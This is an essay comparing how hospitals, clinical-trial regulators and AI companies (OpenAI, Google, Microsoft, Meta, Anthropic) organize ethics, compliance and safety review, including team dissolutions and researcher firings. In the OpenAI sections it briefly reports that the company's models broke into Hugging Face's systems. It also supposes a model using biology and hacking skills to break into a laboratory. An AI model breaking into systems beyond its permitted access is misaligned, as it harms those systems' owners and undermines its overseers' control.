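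OIG has pressed health care companies since the 1990s to separate compliance officers from lawyers, and the industry has broadly accepted the idea, according to JD Supra. Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) describes the 2023 guidance as containing some of OIG's strongest statements yet on the independence of compliance officers.

HHS OIG's guidance says that a compliance officer "should not lead or report to the entity's legal or financial functions", give legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does. The officer should report either to the board or to the chief executive with direct access to the board. HHS OIG also says the officer should not be involved in delivering care, billing or coding, and prefers that the officer have no other job.

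OIG reasons that other duties can make a person less able to find and report violations. Suppose a compliance officer discovers that the hospital has for years billed Medicare for care that its own errors made necessary. The officer should trace the payments and make sure the hospital returns whatever it owes. The general counsel may think the billing is defensible because the rule is unclear, and the finance chief may worry about what repayment would do to the budget. These are all legitimate concerns, but if the officer works for the general counsel or the finance chief, the board may never learn of the disagreement. OIG therefore recommends that the board meet with the officer at least every three months, without other executives for part of each meeting.

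The guidance is voluntary, and some organizations have not followed it. *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* (Kusserow, 2023) reports that legal counsel oversees the compliance officer in 15% of organizations. Hospitals often ask whether their general counsel can also be the compliance officer, according to *Risk Managers Valued in Compliance Program Guidance from OIG*, and no clear legal mandate forbids it.

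There are reasonable arguments for combining the compliance and legal jobs. A small hospital may be unable to pay for two senior people, and OIG allows small organizations some modifications. Compliance also consists largely of interpreting law, so an officer who may not give legal advice will constantly need a lawyer's help. Separating the jobs also complicates confidentiality, because courts generally protect communications made to obtain legal advice but may not protect a compliance officer's own notes. Hospitals therefore often have lawyers direct the most sensitive investigations, which gives lawyers back some of the control OIG wanted to take from them.

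OIG bases its advice on earlier guidance, enforcement cases, industry comments and more than 25 years of monitoring companies that had settled with the government. This experience is extensive, but much of it comes from organizations that got into trouble, and it is not a comparison of similar hospitals with and without the separation. The argument from conflicting duties is still persuasive, at least for large hospitals that can afford both jobs. But it concerns who controls whom, and is not a reason for compliance officers and lawyers to work in isolation.

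In the same guidance, OIG criticizes organizations for often treating compliance and patient safety as wholly separate. It wants a compliance committee that includes the people responsible for quality and patient safety. The committee could also include risk managers, lawyers and finance staff. It would review safety incidents, conduct root-cause analyses, approve plans to fix what went wrong and check whether the fixes worked.

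After the heparin overdose, such a committee could find out about the two vials, have the pharmacy separate them and check the drawers again six months later. But OIG's suggested members include no one from clinical ethics, and the committee's listed tasks don't include checking whether anyone has told the patient.

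## What happened when health systems joined the reviews?

Since 2016 the UK, the European Union and the United States have combined some of the reviews that a medical study must pass, or dropped one of them. These reforms are the closest medicine has come to testing a merger, though none of them put ethicists and safety scientists on the same team. Depending on the reform, the combined reviews shared an application form, a timetable, a decision or the same reviewers.

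| Reform | Form | Timetable | Decision | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's single approval (2016) | One | Parallel | One approval | Central staff took over local legal checks; the ethics committee stayed separate |
| UK combined review of drug trials (compulsory from 2022) | One | Shared | One notice, but both bodies must approve | Separate |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation (2022) | One for all countries | Shared | One in each country | Vary by country |
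| End of US federal gene therapy review (2019) | One fewer | One fewer | Unchanged | One advisory panel stopped reviewing trials |
| US single ethics board rule (2018–2020) | One main application | One | One ethics approval for all sites | One board replaced many |

In Europe, ethics boards are called research ethics committees.

### England's single approval

Before 2016, a study in England's National Health Service (NHS) needed an ethics committee's approval and then permission from each hospital's research office, which repeated many of the same legal checks. *Research approvals iceberg* describes a "low-key" study that 89 professionals had to approve. In 2011 the Academy of Medical Sciences complained in *Complex regulation system means UK not delivering vital health research for patients* that delay and complexity were stifling medical advances without making patients safer.

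The government set up the Health Research Authority (HRA) that year to simplify the system. Ethics committees and hospital research offices each had their own deadlines, and the HRA warned that pressing them separately to go faster might "simply move delays around the system", according to *Opening research sites in multicentre clinical trials within the UK*.

The HRA responded with a single approval, fully introduced in March 2016. Researchers send in one application, and HRA staff check once, for the whole NHS in England, that the study complies with the law while an independent ethics committee reviews it. The reform merged the legal checks into one and put the ethics review on the same form and timetable.

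The Health Research Authority's *HRA Approval* (2017) reported a median wait of about 60 days for ethics approval, including the time researchers took to answer questions. Studies submitted in December 2016 then waited about 20 more days for full approval. The authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) reported that ethics committees took a median of 28 or 29 days in 2025, but full approval took 73 days for commercial studies and 70 for others. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they do not suggest that full approval has become much faster.

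Each hospital still had to agree that it had the staff and facilities to take part. Dunleavy, Board and colleagues (2024), in *Why are organisational approvals needed for low-risk staff studies in the UK?*, timed this step for a survey of people who provide or study palliative care in north-west England. Most of the NHS organisations only had to email a link to their staff. Central approval, including the ethics review, took 25 days. Local agreement took a median of 56 more, although three organisations managed it within a few days because a manager or medical director just read the documents and agreed. This was one study in one region during the pandemic, but it fits the HRA's earlier warning about moving delays around.

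Researchers liked having a national system but still found it slow. Snooks, Khanom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 252 people, mostly university researchers, for *Is bureaucracy being busted in research ethics and governance*. Respondents made 118 comments praising the coordinated national system, 141 complaining of delays and 139 complaining that its parts were poorly connected. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence of what annoyed researchers than of how many were annoyed.

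### Combined review of drug trials

A UK drug trial also needs authorization from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Under the older system, the regulator had 30 days to object and the ethics committee had 60 days to give an opinion, according to *Review of new regulations for the conduct of clinical trials*. Sponsors applied to each separately, and the answers could conflict. For example, if the regulator wanted an extra liver biopsy to check for toxicity, but the committee thought patients were already having too many procedures, the sponsor would be unable to satisfy both.

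In 2018 the two bodies began a pilot in which sponsors sent one application and received one reply. The MHRA's *Combined ways of working* (2019) described the application as "jointly assessed". The Health Research Authority's *The Combined Ways of Working pilot* (2019) said that the reviews were independent and that staff coordinated the outcome so that the two bodies' requests were compatible. The second description is closer to what later became law.

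Combined review became compulsory for drug trials in January 2022, but only as an administrative process, as Jones Day's *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era* (2026) explains. New regulations wrote it into law from April 28, 2026. The Health Research Authority's *The approvals process for applications* sets out the steps:

1. The sponsor submits one application, and the regulator and the committee confirm within 7 days whether it is complete.
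2. Both review it at the same time, and the committee discusses it at a full meeting. They reply within 30 days.
3. If either body is not satisfied, the sponsor gets one consolidated list of questions and has 60 days to answer.
4. The sponsor gets a final answer within 10 days of a complete response.

That makes 107 days at most, unless the sponsor gets an extension or the reviewers consult outside experts.

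Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), the UK makes a joint decision on each trial, but the regulator and the ethics committee still make separate judgments. Their responsibilities overlap because both consider harm. The regulator must consider the trial's safety and the safeguarding of participants. The committee must consider consent, the interests of participants and the public, and whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks and inconveniences. Its members must collectively be able to evaluate the trial's science and medical aspects as well as its ethics.

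The decision is also only partly joint, even though it comes in a single notice. Either body can block the trial, and the notice must identify which body set each condition. If the sponsor has to revise the application, only the body that asked for the changes is required to review them. In the biopsy example, if only the regulator had asked for changes, the committee would not have had to review the extra biopsy before the trial was approved. The regulations describe the two bodies as working "in collaboration with each other", and they can still discuss such a change, but they mainly have to talk when their requests conflict.

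For some lower-risk trials, the committee may be the only body that examines the application closely. The regulator may authorize a "notifiable" trial on the sponsor's word that it qualifies, without assessing it further. The sponsor must have made reasonable enquiries and know of no significant safety concerns. The trial must also meet one of three conditions, for example that the drug already has UK approval and the trial uses it as approved. Trials in children or pregnant women, and first trials of a drug in people, don't qualify. This partly matches the level of review to the risk. Its weakness is that the people proposing the study also vouch for its safety, though an official can check most of the conditions.

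Once a trial is under way, the UK now separates the regulator and the ethics committee more than before. According to the Health Research Authority, sponsors send reports of unexpected serious drug reactions, and annual safety reports, only to the regulator, which contacts the ethics committee if it sees an ethical issue. Combined review trials already worked this way, and all drug trials have since April 2026. Sponsors must still tell both bodies when they take urgent measures to protect participants. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA said in December 2025 that every safety report on an experimental drug must go to the ethics board. The British rule spares committees many reports they cannot interpret, but it relies on the regulator's safety staff to recognize ethical problems.

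### Did combined review save time?

Approvals have certainly become faster since the pilot began.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to both approvals | 91 days with separate decisions | 54 days in the pilot; 41 days in June 2025 |
| Median time for the ethics committee's part | 37 days in 2022 | 29 days in 2025 |
| Official limit | 60 days, not counting the sponsor's time to answer the committee | 107 days, including up to 60 for the sponsor |

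The averages come from DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*, and the medians from the Health Research Authority's *Combined Review* (2026). Some of the saving must come from combined review itself, though it's harder to say how much, since two reviews that run side by side with one round of questions should finish sooner than two uncoordinated ones.

The pilot took applications only by prior agreement and used only some of the ethics committees, so both the sponsors and the reviewers may have been unusually willing. Staffing also affected review times. The regulator lost many experienced assessors, and companies and units that run early trials reported much longer waits in 2022, the year combined review became compulsory, according to *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*. A first reply that used to arrive within 15 days often took 30 or more.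 Some of the later improvement may be recovery from these delays. The regulator also credits AI tools and a wider overhaul of its work, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA*.

The old figures also left out some of the delay. The Health Research Authority's *The way we measure and report on Combined Review is changing* (2026) explains that the clock stopped whenever a committee was waiting for a sponsor's answers, and sponsors had no deadline to reply. An application could therefore take several months and still meet the 60-day target. The new limit allows more days but is stricter because it includes the sponsor's time.

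Faster approval has not yet brought more patients into company trials. Capsul News' *UK Trial Approvals Get Faster as Industry Enrollment Falls* (2026) reports that enrollment in these trials fell for a fifth year, even though the average setup time had dropped from more than 250 days in 2022 to 112. Hospitals still have to open their sites and find participants, and combined review doesn't help with either task.

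### The EU's two-part assessment

The EU faced a harder problem because a trial in ten countries needed approval from ten regulators and at least ten ethics committees. Its Clinical Trials Regulation, adopted in 2014 and applied from January 2022, lets the sponsor submit a single application through one online portal. The British pilot copied much of this process while the UK was preparing to leave the EU.

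The application has two parts. Part I covers the expected benefits, the risks and burdens for participants, and the quality of the drug. One country leads the assessment of Part I and the others comment. Part II covers consent, recruitment, payments to participants, data protection, the suitability of the researchers and hospitals, and compensation for injuries. Each country assesses Part II for itself, then issues a single decision covering both parts.

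A country can reject a favorable conclusion on Part I only for limited reasons, such as concerns that participants would be unsafe or would receive worse treatment than patients there normally do. It must also refuse the trial if an ethics committee whose opinion is valid for the whole country has objected.

The regulation lets each country decide which part its ethics committees see. In the Netherlands, ethics committees assess both parts, so the same people judge the science and the consent form, which is close to a merged team. In Germany, the federal regulator assesses Part I after considering an ethics committee's opinion, and the committee assesses Part II. A country could also show its committee only Part II.

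Ethics committees objected to that possibility from the beginning. The European Commission's first draft, in 2012, did not mention ethics committees, and the final version restored them after protests. Their main complaint is that weighing benefits against risks is an ethical judgment, and it is made in Part I. A committee that saw only Part II could insist on an honest consent form, but might be unable to object to the trial's risks even if it thought them unacceptable. Committees also complained about the deadlines, since many of their members are volunteers with other jobs.

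Sponsors complained about the portal, which was unreliable in its first years, and about countries that wanted different documents for Part II. They also have at most 12 days to answer questions before the application lapses, compared with 60 for British sponsors. A shared timetable speeds up whoever is slowest, but this one leaves little time for a difficult question.

Countries follow the same regulation but use their committees differently, so researchers could in principle compare how often Dutch, German and other reviewers catch the same faults. The comparison would be imperfect because the countries also differ in their hospitals, their laws and the trials they attract. But it would be more informative about merging than another set of average approval times.

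### Dropping a reviewer in the United States

In 2019 the United States ended case-by-case review of gene therapy trials by the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the public panel at NIH. By then the panel could advise on a trial but not block it. The Institute of Medicine had recommended in 2013 that the panel review only exceptional trials that other bodies could not assess adequately, and NIH adopted that limit in 2016. In 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA proposed ending the reviews. They argued that the field had matured and that the FDA, ethics boards and local biosafety committees already reviewed the same issues.

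Officials removed the panel and left the other reviewers as they were, so this was not a merger. Their argument for removing it was strong on technical safety, because the FDA had more expertise and data than the panel and could stop a trial. It was weaker on openness, because the FDA does not review trials in public as the panel did. NIH also stopped requiring researchers to send it safety reports from gene therapy trials, although one of the scandals after Jesse Gelsinger's death had been that NIH had not received most such reports.

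Some public discussion continued. In September 2021, after boys had died in a gene therapy trial for a rare muscle disease, the FDA held a two-day public meeting on the toxicity of a widely used group of viruses. The panel, however, had usually discussed novel trials before they started. Even if it duplicated another body's judgment, it contributed by holding the discussion in public.

### One ethics board for many sites

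The United States also merged ethics boards with one another. Since January 2018, NIH has required a single board for most multisite studies it funds, and the Common Rule extended the requirement to most federally funded multisite research in January 2020. Hospitals still handle local matters, such as state law and training their own researchers.

This merger is less relevant to ethics and safety functions, because it joined people who had the same job and asked the same questions. But it shows one drawback of removing duplicate reviews. When a trial with 53 sites had 53 boards, one might notice a danger that the other 52 had missed, whereas with a single board, its quality matters much more.

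Outsiders have found it hard to judge that quality. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers asked 49 single boards to let them watch meetings or interview staff. Only 20 agreed to take part in any way, including 7 of the 30 commercial boards. The four largest commercial boards all refused. Some administrators wanted to help, but their companies' owners saw no business advantage in it. The refusals leave the public with little evidence that those boards review studies well, though they don't show that the boards review them badly.

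### Counting missed harms

The official British figures have a similar limitation. They measure time, the number of applications and applicants' satisfaction, but not whether reviewers now miss more or fewer dangerous trials. In 2025, 84% of those who gave feedback on the HRA rated it at least 7 out of 10. As with the VHA's IntegratedEthics program, the organization that ran the reform also reported the results.

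People who answered Snooks and colleagues' survey pointed out that delaying or deterring useful research also harms patients, who go without the benefit of its findings. A faster system is therefore better if it misses no more problems than a slower one.

But missed harms would be hard to see even if officials looked for them. UK ethics committees gave final opinions on 837 drug trials through combined review in 2025. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 1 in 200 of all trials despite a serious, avoidable danger, or about four a year. A rise to eight could easily be bad luck, since chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year out of 16. Many of those trials would also end without anyone being hurt.

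A more practical test would be to write applications with deliberate faults, such as an unsafe starting dose or a consent form that leaves out a known risk, and send them to reviewers working separately and to reviewers working together. Some faults should require both kinds of knowledge to spot, such as an extra biopsy that makes sense medically but isn't mentioned in the consent form. If joint review helps, it should catch these faults more often.

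## How have AI labs organized ethics and safety?

No law requires AI companies to have an ethics or safety team in the way that US rules require an ethics board, so companies have organized these staff as they like and changed the structure often. Most of the changes have moved specialists closer to the people who build the products.

### OpenAI's dissolved teams

OpenAI's safety groups have tended to change when their leaders left. OpenAI set up Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness in 2023 after it gave up on replacing Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023).

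Superalignment was the most ambitious of these teams. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured, and chose two prominent researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to lead it. Both resigned in May 2024, and Wired reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*.

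OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research staff. A decent argument for this is that a separate group may develop methods that nobody training the main models uses. Holmes, writing for The Information, thought critics still had good reason to be skeptical, partly because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under chief executive Sam Altman. Researchers who need a lot of computing power also depend on whoever allocates it, whether or not they have their own team.

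Other safety researchers also left. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Kokotajlo did not think the researchers had coordinated their departures, and described people "individually giving up".

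Two months later OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for such AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving, and other teams took in the staff, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also reported that Mira Murati, who had just resigned as chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between cautious safety researchers and the commercial staff. Unnamed sources said employees had nine days to safety-test GPT-4o before its launch.

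In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI called the team "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. By February 2026 the company had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left in July. Some coverage confused the team with the Alignment team, a separate research group. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, for example, describes Achiam as the former head of Alignment.

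OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams dealt with what the company ought to do and for whom, as well as with what its models might do wrong, though OpenAI didn't call either one an ethics team. Closing them left fewer people with time set aside for those questions.

### The July 2026 merger

OpenAI still had a large safety staff. Earlier in 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, put it at about 200 people, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Kolter included everyone working on any kind of safety, so his figure is not directly comparable to Kokotajlo's count, which was less than a tenth as large.

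Kolter listed the preparedness and alignment teams, several groups of investigators, and the safety systems team, which builds guardrails and runs tests. Kolter also included the model policy team, which writes the document on how OpenAI's models should behave. How a model should treat its users is partly an ethical question, so OpenAI's safety staff were already doing some ethics work.

In March 2026 Altman told OpenAI staff that he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to focus on raising money and building data centers, according to The Information. In July Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems,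 reporting to Glaese.

In a memo quoted by Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, Chen explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". This reasoning is plausible, since a safety team that waits for a finished model will have little time to test it if the next one is due in a few weeks. Glaese's background is also in alignment rather than sales.

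But the executive who now has to consider delaying a model for safety reasons is also responsible for research on the next one. And Chen took the short release cycles as given, although OpenAI chose them. It could also have given its testers more time by releasing models less often.

According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Either the first attempt had not solved the coordination problems, or later changes had undone it.

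### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company revised in April 2025, sets out how it handles models that might cause severe harm. Staff test whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews the results and the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's executives, who decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, oversees the process and can delay a launch.

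In 2025, OpenAI consolidated "all governance" of safety under the advisory group, according to a spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Sandhini Agarwal, the group's chair at the time, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios. Joaquin Candela, who had run Preparedness, stepped down and became an intern on one of OpenAI's healthcare teams.

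Kolter depends less on the company than these employees do, because his main job is running Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. He knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015 (Fortune, 2025), but that is weak evidence of a conflict of interest ten years later. A bigger limitation is that committee members with other jobs rely on OpenAI's staff for most of what they know about a model.

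This process is for severe harms, so a proposal to sell a companion chatbot to fourteen-year-olds would not have to go through the Safety Advisory Group unless the model also had one of the dangerous capabilities. The board's committee could take up the question, but the framework does not assign anyone to raise it.

OpenAI can still slow down after the merger. In August 2026 it said it would delay development of its next model, Astra, to strengthen internal security, Female Invest reported. By then its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the US government had restricted the release of powerful models. Those pressures could have caused the delay under any reporting structure.

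### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Relaying the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) wrote that OpenAI had given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

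OpenAI disputed this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

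In both accounts, specialists in different dangers work under different leaders, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still make up a team.

Constantin warned in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has it, but Jain also runs the rest of the safety organization, whereas a head of preparedness would keep track of it full-time. OpenAI had hired someone for that post earlier in the year, and Engadget noted in July that the person was still there. The spokesperson did not mention the post.

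The arrangement matters most for dangers that span more than one subject. Suppose a new model is only fairly good at biology and hacking, but can use both to break into a laboratory and run its equipment. The biologists and the security experts might each conclude that it falls below their threshold. A team that studies both subjects could notice the combined danger. Jain could too, but only if both groups report the relevant details and Jain has time to compare them.

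OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, according to the Financial Times. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Both explanations could be true, since specialists who work beside the engineers may well get problems fixed sooner, and a company with fewer separate teams may look tidier to investors.

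### OpenAI's only ethicist

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July 2026 without a public announcement. One unnamed person familiar with the role told the Financial Times that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had not been replaced. OpenAI's published reply did not contradict this. The spokesperson denied that ethics had a single owner, and said that ethical considerations were "deeply embedded into the model-building process" and that several research teams were responsible for them.

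Bakalar had made a similar point at a conference shortly before, saying that an AI company should not rely on a single employee as its "moral centre" because ethics is everyone's responsibility. But Bakalar's own job at the time was to lead ethics work. Wanting every engineer to think about ethics is consistent with wanting somebody to notice when they don't.

Part of an ethicist's job is to raise questions before anyone has a practical reason to. In IE Insights' *Who Decides AI's Values?*, Bakalar advises developers of a new technology to ask early what they would do if it became very popular and how it might affect people in the long run. An engineer with a deadline next week is unlikely to spend much time on these questions. Hospital ethics committees often hear of a problem only when somebody recognizes it as an ethical one, and an embedded ethics function depends even more on that recognition.

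OpenAI also writes about safety far more than about ethics. In *Competing visions of ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) found that the company's public communication mostly used the language of safety and risk and made little use of the vocabulary of academic ethics. Employees may discuss fairness or dependence under other names, so the study shows more about how OpenAI presents itself than about what its teams do.

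### Three dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

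The researchers disagreed. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they wrote that the way the company had discussed the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Korbak said the stated reason for Korbak's dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organization OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

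Neither side has published enough to settle who is right. A company preparing a powerful model has good reasons to guard its secrets, and safety researchers sometimes need to show outsiders what they know. Either way, all three worked for the company whose models they were checking, and it could dismiss them whether or not safety had its own department.

### Google

Google had a similar fight over a separate ethics team, the Ethical AI group, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led within the research division. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said she had been fired. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, writes that Google fired her following criticism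 of its stance on diversity, and notes that the company disputed this.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, after Mitchell had searched work emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company, but Mitchell's supporters saw the firing as punishment for criticism. The same disagreement arose at OpenAI five years later, when the company also cited employees' handling of information. The day before the firing, Google had announced that several groups working on responsible AI would report to one vice president, Marian Croak.

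A different team, Responsible Innovation, reviewed products and research against the AI principles Google had published in 2018. It worked outside the product groups and did much of what an ethics function does. In January 2024 Wired reported that Google had split up the team as its leader, Jen Gennai, left. Most of its staff went to trust and safety, which handles abuse of Google's services. Google said the change would strengthen the work.

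This is probably the closest any large AI company has come to a merged team, because people who judged whether projects were acceptable joined people who looked for harm. The move might have helped the reviewers, since trust and safety is a large division and product managers are used to working with it. It could also have narrowed their work, because a division that deals with scams and abusive content every day may struggle to find time for a project that breaks no rule but might still be a bad idea.

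Google DeepMind, which develops Google's main AI models, described two internal councils on its website in 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council checked research and projects against the company's AI principles. It was chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from very powerful AI.

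The councils therefore divide their work by the scale of the danger rather than between ethics and safety. The first considers both whether a project is acceptable and whether it might cause ordinary kinds of harm, and the second specializes in the largest dangers. Google doesn't have to decide whether, say, biased medical advice is an ethical problem or a safety problem, but it does have to decide when a danger is large enough for the second council. Senior executives run both councils, whose members all work for Google.

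### Microsoft

Until 2023, Microsoft had both a central policy office and a separate team of ethicists. The Office of Responsible AI set company-wide rules, and Ethics and Society researched possible harms and advised product teams on how to apply the rules.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 people at its largest in 2020, Platformer reported in March 2023. Microsoft moved most of them to other teams in October 2022, then laid off the rest as part of about 10,000 job cuts. In a recording leaked to Platformer, a senior manager told the team that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were pressing to get OpenAI's models into products very quickly.

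Microsoft told Fortune that the team had played a "key role", but that the company had been moving its responsible AI work into product and design teams for several years and had hundreds of people working on AI ethics. If so, the team's seven or so ethicists were a small part of the total, but they may still have been hard to replace. A product designer who knows that a system must be "fair" often needs someone to explain what that means for a particular screen or dataset, and a policy office that writes rules for a whole company is not well placed to do that.

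Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, runs within the same division as the company's lawyers. Product teams must report "sensitive uses" to the office, including systems that could injure someone, threaten human rights, or affect a person's access to things like jobs, credit or housing. Microsoft therefore has an embedded model with a central check on the riskiest cases. Putting ethics reviewers in a division with lawyers raises some of the worries that led US health officials to keep hospital compliance officers separate from the general counsel.

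Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve releases of OpenAI's most advanced models. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The board's power to refuse did not prevent the test because the people running it did not ask the board first.

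### Meta

Meta had two groups, Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI. Responsible Innovation had about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, who considered the possible harms of new products. Meta disbanded it in September 2022 and said most of its members stayed and worked directly with product teams. Responsible AI worked on issues such as fairness in Meta's algorithms. Bove reports that Meta decentralized this group in 2022, and The Information reported in November 2023 that the company had broken it up. Most of its staff joined the generative AI product group, and others joined the AI infrastructure group.

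Bakalar had joined Responsible AI in May 2019, when it was recruiting ethicists after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users. Responsible AI's leaders included Candela, who later headed Preparedness at OpenAI. These details come from *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (roughly, "Silicon Valley's giants no longer need ethicists, again"), an essay by 波波夫 (2026) for the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent.

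According to the essay, Bakalar turned abstract principles into checks that engineers could apply throughout a product's development, but after the 2023 breakup, ethics review at Meta became a formality and commercial pressure drove Bakalar out. The description of the checks suggests that an embedded model can work when someone senior designs and maintains it. The claim about why Bakalar left is weaker, because Bakalar stayed at Meta for well over a year after the breakup and has not publicly confirmed that explanation.

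Meta has no central ethics team comparable to the ones it closed, and relies on product staff and pre-launch reviews. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks. Automation may handle routine changes well and leave people more time for the difficult ones. It works badly if a product team describes a risky change as routine, much as Keystone's reviewer accepted that the checklist study was exempt.

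In February 2025, Meta published a Frontier AI Framework for its most powerful models. Like OpenAI's written rules, it is about severe harm. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and would stop developing one that made such an attack uniquely possible. Experts from several disciplines contribute to the assessment, but Meta's senior managers make the decision.

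### Anthropic

Anthropic has kept more of this work in specialized groups. Its alignment researchers study whether models have hidden aims or deceive people. The safeguards team looks for and tries to prevent misuse of its Claude models. The societal impacts team studies how people use Claude and how it affects them, which is close to what Meta and OpenAI expected of their ethicists. Anthropic also has a small program on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system could have experiences or interests that matter morally.

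The separate groups share some tools. The societal impacts team helped create Clio, a system that sorts large numbers of conversations by topic without showing staff the individual ones. The team used it to learn what people ask Claude for, and safeguards staff used it to find networks of accounts producing spam.

In August 2025, the model welfare work also led Anthropic to let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but described the change as a precaution with little downside. A team that looks only for harm to people would have had no reason to propose it.

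In March 2026, Anthropic moved its societal impacts researchers, its economists and the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities into a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder. An ethics group and a safety group now report to the same person, whose main job is the effect of AI on the public rather than developing the next model. That may protect their independence, but it could also distance them from the engineers, which is the problem OpenAI said it was trying to fix.

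Anthropic makes decisions about severe risk under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no shares in the company but can appoint board members. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is also the chief science officer. Kaplan understands the models very well, but he has helped build them and owns part of the company.

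In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a policy commitment to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It introduced regular risk reports and public safety goals, and argued that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors continued. The executives who follow the policy can therefore change it. The policy concerns catastrophic harm, as do the frameworks at OpenAI and Meta, so the societal impacts and welfare staff can advise on a release but have no formal power under it to block one.

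### Comparing the arrangements

None of these companies fits one arrangement perfectly, and several use more than one.

| Arrangement | Closest example | What it joined or kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Google before 2024 | Responsible Innovation reviewed projects; trust and safety dealt with abuse |
| Merged team | Google from 2024 | Most of the Responsible Innovation staff joined trust and safety |
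| Merged reporting line | OpenAI from July 2026 | Safety and research, not safety and ethics |
| | Anthropic from March 2026 | Societal impacts and tests for dangerous capabilities |
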